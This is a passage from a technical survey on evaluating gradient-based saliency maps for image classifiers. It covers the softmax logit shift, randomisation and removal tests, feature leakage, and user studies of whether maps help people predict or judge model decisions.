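Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved this in a few lines. With logits f, the softmax probability of class i is:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

Their argument has four steps:

1. Choose any function g(x) of the image and add it to every logit.
2. The numerator becomes exp(fᵢ + g), which equals exp(g) × exp(fᵢ). Every term of the sum below it gains the same factor, exp(g).
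3. The factor cancels, so all the probabilities stay the same for every image.
4. Each logit's gradient has gained the gradient of g, which can point anywhere because g was arbitrary.

Take the four-input model from the first section as class A, with a second class B whose logit is 0. Adding g = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5x₄ to both logits gives:

| | Original | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of A | 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₄ + 1 | x₁ + 1 |
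| Logit of B | 0 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5x₄ |
| A minus B | 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₄ + 1 | 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₄ + 1 |
| Gradient of A's logit | (3, −2, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Cosine with the target (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.82 | 1 |

The shifted gradient matches the target perfectly and suggests that only x₁ matters, but the predictions depend on x₂ and x₄ exactly as before. In the first section, changing this gradient also changed the model because B's logit was fixed at 0, but a real classifier can adjust the logits of all its classes.

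Some gradients are immune to the shift. The gradient of the difference between two logits stays the same because the gradient of g cancels. So do the gradients of the probabilities, the log-probabilities and the usual classification loss, all of which depend only on the probabilities. For the loss of class i, the formula is:

gradient of loss = −(gradient of fᵢ) + Σ pⱼ × (gradient of fⱼ)

The shift subtracts the gradient of g from the first term and adds it to the second, since the probabilities add up to 1.

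Ross and colleagues, GradMask, Chan and colleagues, and Torres Figueroa and colleagues all trained on gradients from this immune group. Noack and colleagues and Ganz and colleagues used the gradients of class logits, as did Etmann and colleagues in their alignment score. A simple way to correct logit gradients is to subtract their average over all the classes. In the example, this gives (1.5, −1, 0, 0.25) for A in both versions.

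Even loss gradients can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε × sin(mx), to the loss. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. This is a weaker objection than the shift, because it requires a very jagged network, while the shift works for perfectly smooth functions. Researchers can also make models produce chosen maps while leaving their outputs unchanged or nearly unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example in an ImageNet classifier.

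### Matching a target with a shift

The derivation below extends the argument to target maps. It doesn't come from Srinivas and Fleuret's paper or from any of the papers on training towards targets.

If each training image has one target, for its correct class, there is always a smooth function g whose gradient at each image equals the target minus the current gradient of the correct class's logit. This is because the training set is a finite number of separate points, and a smooth function can have any gradient at each of them. Adding g to every logit makes the gradient of the correct class's logit equal the target at every training image, without changing any predictions. Shrinking the targets first would also satisfy the term in Noack and colleagues' loss that keeps the gradient small.

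This only shows that a model can get a perfect score without its predictions changing. An optimiser may not find such a g, and a match on the training images may not hold on new ones. In the linear example, the match holds for every possible input.

Ganz and colleagues' targets are harder to match this way because each class has its own target, and g adds the same gradient to every logit. But three of their four kinds of target have the form r − x, where r is a representative image of the class and x is the current image. These targets all share the term −x, which is the gradient of g = −½ Σ xᵢ².

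Imagine a network whose logits contain nothing but this g. It gives every class the same probability for every image, so it can only guess. If x and r have equal length and the cosine between them is c, its agreement with the target is

cosine(−x, r − x) = (1 − c) / √(2 − 2c) = √((1 − c) / 2)

The cosine between the target and the gradient is 0.71 for c = 0 and 0.32 for c = 0.8. For example, if x = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the target is (−1, 1) and the gradient is (−1, 0), so the cosine is 0.71.

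Two photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1 usually have a high c, because all their values are positive. But g can also include a linear term, Σ mᵢxᵢ, where m is the average photograph. The gradient of g is then m − x, and the same formula applies to the photographs after subtracting m. Two unrelated photographs then have a c of about 0 on average, so the guessing network's cosine returns to roughly 0.7. The cosine is even higher for class-mean targets, because the mean of one class is close to the mean of all of them. If, after subtracting m, the class mean is a fifth as long as the photograph and at right angles to it, the network's cosine is 0.98.

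The shift is less helpful with the diffusion targets, which are differences between two score functions. With two classes, the ideal targets point in opposite directions, so a shared gradient that matches one must oppose the other. But the targets for the nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem may share a component that points away from the correct class.

However, the published training methods did change predictions, whereas a pure shift leaves accuracy unchanged on both attacked and unaltered images. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, even targets made from one arbitrary photograph per class made networks much more robust and less accurate on unaltered images. The robustness results still don't show how much of the agreement came from the change in predictions and how much from a shift. Also reporting agreement for the gradient of the log-probability would help separate the two.

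### What a logit gradient may describe instead

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they so often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit for a class also implicitly estimates how probable the image is given that class. The logit's gradient is then a score function, and it looks meaningful when the estimate is close to the real distribution of photographs.

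They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by training some networks with an extra loss that improved the estimate and one with a loss that made it worse. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured accuracy, which should drop little if the gradient map is good. Gradients from the networks with better estimates did best on this test, and gradients from the network with the worse estimate did worst. However, the loss designed to improve the estimate also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.01% to 72.20%.

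A network that classifies well despite missing pixels would score well on this test even if its maps were poor. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ran a second version, in which they used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove but always classified the images with the ordinary network. The gradients of the networks with better estimates identified the dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's gradients did.

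This result is a problem for using removal to measure faithfulness. A map can score well on the removal test for a network that wasn't used to produce it, presumably because the map shows which pixels matter in photographs generally. A target map from a person or a diffusion model might score well for the same reason.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same throughout can't show what the trained network learned.

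The input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps, the kind that Torres Figueroa and colleagues used as targets, did not. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive values to most of the digit.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gave maps in which the bird remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The Spearman correlation with the original map also stayed high when it was computed on absolute values, but when the signs were kept it dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone who scored only absolute values could therefore conclude that randomising part of the network had barely changed the explanation.

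Some of these maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. If a target map follows an object's outline, a map can resemble it just by tracing edges.

A map that passes the randomisation test may still be misleading. The shifted gradient in the linear example would pass because it changes when the weights do. Failing the test may not prove that a map is misleading, either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both looked different from the maps of a random network. The difference is harder to see in a photograph of a single bird, where any map that covers the bird looks right.

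### Removing pixels and retraining

A removal test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. But a photograph full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall because the image is strange rather than because it lost important evidence. To avoid this problem, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method from Hooker and colleagues, deletes the pixels from all the training and test images and then trains a new network on the altered images.

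Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied this test to the loss gradients of CIFAR-10 networks. They also used the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which deletes the lowest-ranked pixels, so a better map reduces accuracy less. They deleted 10% to 90% of the pixels and compared each map with a random ranking.

Networks trained against stronger attacks generally scored better on both tests, except when keep-and-retrain was applied to the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as scores improved, and the decline was almost perfectly steady apart from the same exception.

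Kim and colleagues warn against judging a map by its sharpness, and they conclude from the tests that adversarial training makes gradients reflect the network's internal representation better. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A new network classifies the images in these tests, so the results show that the highlighted pixels contain information about the class, not that the original network used it. For example, suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's metal token and its map correctly highlights the token. After the token is deleted, a newly trained network may be just as accurate because it uses the lungs, and the correct map would get a poor score.

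A new network can also learn to recognise an object from the shape of the deleted region. If the map covers a whole aeroplane, for example, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves an aeroplane-shaped gap.

### Do the largest gradients mark the most useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, argue that removing the top pixels isn't enough, because the test never checks whether the bottom pixels are any worse. Their version, DiffROAR, trains one new network on images that show only the top-ranked k% of pixels and another on images that show only the bottom-ranked k%:

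DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels

If the two networks reach 70% and 60%, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

| Images and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN), small network | Positive | More strongly positive |
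| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), small network | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 and ten broad ImageNet classes, ResNets | Negative when fewer than 40% of pixels are visible | Positive |

Stronger attacks during training raised the scores further on all four datasets. Shah and colleagues got similar results with loss gradients, so the softmax shift can't be the explanation.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR relies on new networks, which might learn different features from the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern that appears in every image, so it gives no information about the class.

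Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed a prediction, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient marks places where evidence appears in other images as well as in this one. When the researchers always put the digit in the top block, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that block.

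A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The model S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is always 1 for the first five inputs and 0 for the rest. If the evidence is in x₃, the gradient gives x₁ the same weight, although x₁ is 0. A linear model can't avoid this because its gradient is the same for every image. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same problem, even though it is flexible enough for its gradient to single out x₃. In their experiments, the gradient of an adversarially trained network of the same design did single out x₃.

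The leaked gradient is accurate in the sense that changing the inputs it highlights can change the output. Setting x₁ to 1 would change the output, and drawing a digit over the square pattern might change a BlockMNIST prediction. But the map doesn't show which parts of the input produced the current prediction. People who draw target maps usually mark those parts, so they would mark only the digit, and the standard network would get a low agreement score even though it relies on exactly what they marked.

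### Training without a target map

Networks can also be trained for cleaner gradients with no picture of what the gradient should look like. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, did this as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient for a training image.
2. Replace the pixels with the lowest gradient values by random values.
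3. Run both the original and the altered image through the network.
4. Update the weights to reduce the classification loss plus λ times the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities.

The loss is lower when the network gives the same answer after the supposedly unimportant pixels change. It doesn't specify which pixels those should be, so an annotator can't push the network towards a plausible but irrelevant region. The divergence compares probabilities, which stay the same when the same value is added to every logit, so such a shift can reduce the divergence only by changing which pixels step 2 selects.

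Ismail and colleagues evaluated their specially trained network by removing parts of the input, rather than by comparing its salience maps with a target. On MNIST, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the black background. Accuracy fell faster for this network than for an ordinary one, whichever of several gradient-based methods ranked the pixels.

We would expect a steeper fall from a more accurate map, but also from a network that uses fewer pixels, because deleting those few destroys most of its evidence. The training encourages the network to use fewer pixels, so the result doesn't distinguish more accurate maps from a change in how the network classifies. This is a milder version of the problem with scoring a model on its own training target.

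Ismail and colleagues ran this removal test only on MNIST because they knew what an uninformative pixel looks like there. On the same digits, replacing pixels with the average grey value gave a different accuracy curve from replacing them with black, and retraining after the replacement gave a third. They argue that removal tests may be unreliable when nobody knows what an uninformative pixel should look like. Even black isn't always neutral, since blacking out the left side of an 8 can produce a 3.

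### How reliable are removal tests?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used removal tests to rank four saliency methods and an edge detector on a CIFAR-10 network, without retraining it. The edge detector should do badly because it ignores the network.

The gradient multiplied by the input performed best when pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs, performed best when they were replaced with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, so that a good map should cause only a slow fall, the edge detector was one of the two best methods. It gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting a plain sky with an average colour removes little that the network relies on.

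The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and leaving out the edge detector reduced that to 0.37. So even when one type of map clearly scores best on average over 10,000 images, another may be more trustworthy for the next image. They tested a single network, and they present their results as showing that these scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

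*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the choice of replacement matters even for linear models. The best ranking comes from the gradient multiplied by the input if removing a pixel means setting it to 0, and from the gradient alone if it means adding random noise. These rankings can differ, and each is correct for its own kind of removal. In the four-input model at the input (1, 2, 5, 8), where S = 4, setting x₄ to 0 lowers the score by 4 and setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 3, so x₄ seems more important. Adding 0.5 to x₄ changes the score by only 0.25, while adding 0.5 to x₁ changes it by 1.5, so by this measure x₁ seems more important.

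Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. Starting from an empty image and adding the most important pixels first gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the score came from images far outside the normal range. None of the existing replacements they tried could both remove information and keep the image natural. The network confidently predicted a class for many of the supposedly empty images.

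*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes making naturalness part of the definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have trained on inputs changed in that way. Ismail and colleagues' networks come closer to meeting this definition than ordinary ones because they trained on images with random pixels. But the test changed the high-ranked pixels, whereas training had changed the low-ranked ones.

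Removal tests also measure only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that a network can reach the same prediction on a partly masked image using different internal features from those it used on the original. A map that preserves the prediction may therefore explain a calculation the network did not perform on the full image.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to avoid these problems is to build models whose workings are known in advance. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small hand-built networks with formulas for the correct importance of each input. The correct answer still depends on the reference input that each contribution is measured against. In the example above, x₄ contributes 4 compared with a reference of 0 and nothing compared with a reference of 8. Results on small networks also may not carry over to large ones.

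Researchers can test an explanation of a large model by changing something in the model and comparing the effect with what the explanation predicted. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP importance had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured size of the effect, and close to zero with its direction. These figures can't be transferred to image gradients because the features weren't pixels, but an explanation that picks out influential features may still be wrong about the direction of their effect. Human-drawn maps have no signs, so comparing an explanation with them could not reveal that kind of error.

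Researchers can run a similar test on models trained towards target regions. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a vision-language model with a reward for salience maps that match the relevant region. The researchers added noise to either the foreground or the background of the test images. Compared with the original model, the trained one lost more accuracy when the noise was in the foreground and less when it was in the background. This is better evidence that the model relies on the foreground than the agreement score is, because the test doesn't use a salience map. Noise is still an unnatural change, but a general loss of robustness would have made the trained model lose more accuracy in both cases.

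### Two ways to misread an agreement score

A low agreement score can be a truthful warning, and a high one can hide the same problem. The pneumonia model from the first section can produce both:

S = 0.2 × lung + 4 × f(marker)

As before, f stops rising once the marker reaches 1. The target map is (1, 0), because a radiologist would mark only the lung.

| Hospital token | Marker value | Gradient | Cosine with the target |
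| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faint | 0.5 | (0.2, 4) | 0.05 |
| Clear | 3 | (0.2, 0) | 1 |

With the faint token, the gradient correctly shows the shortcut but scores almost 0, so anyone who treats agreement as interpretability would reject the more informative map. Training that raises the score might fix the model, but it might also remove the gradient at the marker while the model keeps using the marker. With the clear token, the model already uses the marker with no gradient there, and the score is perfect.

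A model can also score low even though it relies on the target features. The BlockMNIST networks relied on the digit, but their gradients highlighted the square pattern as well. So neither a high nor a low score is enough to establish what the model relies on.

A well-chosen removal test does show what the pneumonia model relies on. Setting the marker to 0 lowers S by 2 even when the token is faint, which is ten times the effect of changing the lung value by one unit. Removing the token doesn't produce an unnatural image, because many real X-rays have no token. But someone has to suspect the token before they can test for it, and a map trained to cover the lungs gives them less reason to suspect it.

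## Do people understand a model better when its maps match the target?

Someone who studied enough salience maps from the pneumonia model might notice a bright spot on the hospital's token and stop expecting a low score for every patient with clear lungs. Researchers can test for this kind of understanding directly by giving people a task that depends on it and comparing the results of those who saw the model's maps with those who saw none. Several groups have run such tests, but almost always on ordinary networks rather than networks trained towards a target map.

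### Designing a fair test

Researchers commonly test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its output for new images or to judge whether a given prediction is correct. People can do well at the first task without understanding the model. If a classifier labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, anyone who can name the animals will predict 95% of its outputs. Researchers therefore need plenty of images that the classifier gets wrong, or classes that participants can't tell apart.

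Maps can also reveal the model's prediction. Suppose a program coloured every map red when the model predicted "wolf" and blue when it predicted "husky". People who could see the maps during the test would predict every output correctly without learning why the model produced it. If researchers hide the maps during the test, people have to rely on whatever rule they learned from earlier maps.

Finally, people may look longer at an image when it comes with a map. To check for this, researchers can give one group maps unrelated to the model.

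### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, took all of these precautions. They collected data from 1,150 people online and set three tasks, each with about 240 people who had passed their checks. Each person belonged to one of eight groups of about 30 and went through these steps:

1. Study five images, each with the model's prediction. Six groups also saw maps, each from a different method. One group saw maps that ignored the model, and one saw no maps.
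2. Predict the model's output for seven new images, without any maps.
3. Repeat both steps twice.

The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, with the results of the three rounds combined. In the last round of one task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without maps, a ratio of 1.34.

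In the first task, the network told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two plant families whose leaves non-experts can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than those of the group without maps:

| Maps studied | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
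| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maps that ignore the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients (averages gradients between a blank image and the real one) | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

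The wolf task is a problem for treating agreement with human maps as a measure of interpretability. Someone asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would mark the animal, but the network was using the background. The most useful maps were presumably those that highlighted the snow, and they would score badly against an outline of the wolf, although Colin and colleagues did not compute that agreement. If training had moved the maps onto the animal while the network kept using the snow, participants would have lost their best clue to how the network classified the images.

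None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the model uses but not what it uses about them. Knowing that the model uses a fox's ears doesn't tell you whether it relies on their size, shape or color. They tested this idea by using LPIPS to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less useful the maps had been. This correlation comes from six methods on only three tasks, so it may largely reflect other differences between the tasks. But the limitation applies to target maps too, because a gradient could match a person's map of the fox's ears perfectly without showing which property of the ears matters.

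Faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness either. Colin and colleagues scored each method with a removal test and found a weak, possibly negative, relationship with usefulness. A good removal score therefore can't replace a test with people. Removal tests can be unreliable, though, so this result doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful.

### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject the predictions of a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some people also saw one of these aids:

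- A Grad-CAM map.
- A map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the network's confidence as high as possible.
- A map from a separate program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier.
- The three training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the photograph.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, automatically accepting predictions above a confidence threshold gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw maps were right about 87% to 89% of the time. The map that didn't depend on the classifier also produced results in that range, so at least some of the benefit may have come from directing people to the object rather than from information about the network.

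When the test also included adversarial images, the benefit of maps almost disappeared:

| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or similar training images than with confidence alone. On adversarial dog images, every type of explanation tended to make people accept the network's mistakes. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers and ImageNet photographs, the five using Grad-CAM scored 68.0% and the six using similar training images scored 76.7%.

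Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether agreement with human annotations predicts people's accuracy. They scored each map against a box that a person had drawn around the object, using three measures: overlap, whether the overlap reached 0.5, and the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21, the largest of which accounts for about 5% of the variance. In all other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

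This comparison used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, because a box around the true object doesn't show where a map for the wrong class should be. The right decision was therefore always to accept the network's classification, and a person's accuracy was how often they accepted. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that well-placed maps make people more willing to agree with the network, not that they help people notice its mistakes.

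### Convincing maps for wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes directly in 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies covered four explanation methods on ImageNet photographs and a collection of bird species. Participants did not see the class names, so they had to use the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked the correct class, then picked the class that they thought the model had predicted. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

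| Result | Birds | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Picked the model's prediction when the model was right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Picked the model's prediction when the model was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

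When the model misidentified a bird, people could pick out its prediction about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four classes, but they had almost no idea which class was correct. The maps gave some information about the model's choice, but not enough to show that it was wrong.

People's confidence in a prediction was almost uncorrelated with how well the Grad-CAM map covered the object, as measured by overlap and two versions of the pointing game. These scores also did not predict which of the four classes people picked.

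Participants still valued the explanations. They would prefer a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task but 3.5 after learning how well they had done, so asking people whether they understand a map is a poor substitute for testing them.

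Kim, Meister and colleagues compared results with chance rather than with a group that saw no maps, because without class names such a group would have had nothing to go on. This makes it hard to tell how much people learned about the model and how much they relied on which map looked tidiest. There is weak evidence that they relied on looks from a test that revealed the true class of each ImageNet photograph. When the model was right, revealing the class lowered accuracy at picking the correct class from 51.2% to 49.2% for Grad-CAM, and from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches. The researchers suggest that the names led people to favour maps that covered the object, which would fit a preference for plausible maps over informative ones, but the drops are small enough to be chance.

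*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, since their answers can vary greatly. It also argues that *HIVE* presents networks such as ProtoPNet in a way that doesn't match how they classify an image. These objections mainly concern explanations by example, not the Grad-CAM results above.

### Recognising a picture from its important parts

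Another kind of study uses the map to decide which pixels people can see. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 people whether a face looked happy or angry. They first saw only the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest. The visible share then rose in steps to 60%, by which point everyone recognised the expression.

People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, less accurate with layer-wise relevance propagation and least accurate with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. When the researchers gave the same partly hidden faces to the network, no method was clearly best, and the plain gradient sometimes gave the highest accuracy.

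This supports using people to judge how readable a map is. But guided backpropagation, which worked best for people, produced maps that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. A map can therefore show people the parts of a face they need while revealing little about the network. The task doesn't require understanding the network, since a person only has to recognise a smile.

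Dawoud and colleagues also had participants name objects from their visible parts. They revealed only about 10% to 15% of each image, which they note as another limitation because it could have removed evidence that the classifier was using a shortcut. In the wolf task, for example, a person who saw only the wolf's head would probably name the animal quickly and never find out that the classifier was relying on the snow.

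### The evidence on trained gradients

None of the networks that produced the maps in these studies were trained to match their gradients to a target. The closest evidence on trained gradients comes from Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised the size of a network's input gradients. Their penalty uses no target map, though shrinking the gradients could be seen as matching them to a map of zeros.

Eleven people took part in a pilot study. Each saw 30 images of digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them as a different digit. The three networks were an ordinary one, one trained with the gradient penalty, and one trained by defensive distillation, which uses another network's probabilities as labels. Without seeing the original digit, participants gave the two answers they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely choose, or said that no answer was plausible.

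| Result | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits: people's first answer matched the mistake | 2.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits: mistake "reasonable" | 26.0% | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| House numbers: people's first answer matched the mistake | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| House numbers: mistake "reasonable" | 63.3% | 81.5% | 25.4% |

The penalised network's mistakes seemed the most reasonable, but the differences from the ordinary network in the "reasonable" rows had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Eleven people each judged 30 images, which gives 330 judgements, or about 55 for each combination of network and dataset. The definition of "reasonable" is also generous, because it includes images that people couldn't recognise as any digit, so an attack that made a digit illegible would count in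 the network's favour.

People in this study judged altered images and were not shown any gradients. The images give some information about the direction of the gradients because the attacks follow them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also displayed examples of the gradients and judged the penalised network's to be smoother and more intuitive, but said that they could not make any quantitative claims. The study therefore suggests that a gradient penalty can make a network's errors look more sensible to people, but it doesn't show that people can use the network's gradients to predict those errors.

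### The missing comparison

None of these studies showed people maps from two versions of the same network, one trained to match target maps and one trained without them. Fel and colleagues compared harmonised networks' decisions about partly hidden animals with people's, but they did not test whether people could predict the networks' decisions.

Colin and colleagues' method could answer the question with one addition. Each network would need its own group without maps, because training towards human maps may make a network easier to predict even if nobody sees its gradients. Suppose the results were as follows (these numbers are invented):

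| Network | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 60% | 72% | 1.20 |
| Trained towards human maps | 75% | 78% | 1.04 |

The maps add only 3 points to people's accuracy in predicting the trained network, compared with 12 points for the ordinary one. A study that tested only the people with maps would find 78% accuracy for the trained network and 72% for the ordinary one, and readers might wrongly conclude that training had made the maps more useful. People would predict the trained network better because it behaves more as they expect, which would still be a real benefit.

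The experiment should also include a network trained on scrambled targets, to check that any improvement depends on what the targets show. Some of the networks should rely on a shortcut outside the target region, because a plausible map could do the most harm in those cases.

Recent work on another kind of explanation gives little reason to assume that people understand a model better when its maps match the target. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that change an input until the model gives a different answer, and compared seven automatic measures with people's ratings of those explanations. On one dataset, several measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with rated qualities such as satisfaction. On another, some correlations were positive, between 0.37 and 0.52. If the direction of the correlation can change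 between settings, researchers need to check a measure against people's judgments in each new one. However, the study used ratings rather than tests of understanding, and its explanations were not salience maps.

### Is plausibility worth aiming for?

Some researchers think explanations should not aim to be plausible at all. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that plausible explanations can increase unwarranted trust in a model ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people ask for an explanation to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct. Training a model to be plausible serves a different goal from the user's, so Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility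 an ethical issue.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that agreement scores compare an explanation with prior knowledge independent of the model, so they give unfairly low scores to correct explanations of models that work in unexpected ways.

Extra trust can be dangerous even when it seems to help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is right in 80 out of 100 cases. Without maps, doctors accept 64 of its 80 correct diagnoses and reject 14 of its 20 wrong ones, so they make the right decision in 78 cases. With plausible maps, they accept 72 correct diagnoses and reject 8 wrong ones, so they make the right decision in 80 cases. Their accuracy has improved, but they now accept 12 wrong diagnoses instead of 6.

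The user studies support only part of this concern. In *HIVE*, people believed most of the wrong predictions that came with a Grad-CAM map, but the study had no group without maps, so we can't tell how much of that belief the maps caused. If plausibility increased trust, we would also expect people to be more confident when a map covered the object well, but Kim, Meister and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Coverage of the object is only a rough measure of plausibility, so a better one might give a different result. None of these studies used maps trained to be convincing, which could have a larger effect.

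One argument for plausibility is that people can't use a map they can't read. Colin and colleagues note that a complete list of a network's weights would be an entirely faithful explanation but far too complex to understand. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients from their study after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility as one of its goals on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

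*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may gain more from an explanation that makes sense in context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. The users it describes never asked how the algorithm worked. But a doctor who has no interest in gradients still needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on the hospital's token. The paper also warns that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or even true.

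Part of this disagreement comes from using "plausible" for two properties. A map can be easy to read because it has a few clear regions, or because it highlights what the reader expected. A map with a clear bright spot on the hospital's token has only the first property. The arguments about noise and complexity support making maps readable, but not moving the bright spot to the lungs.

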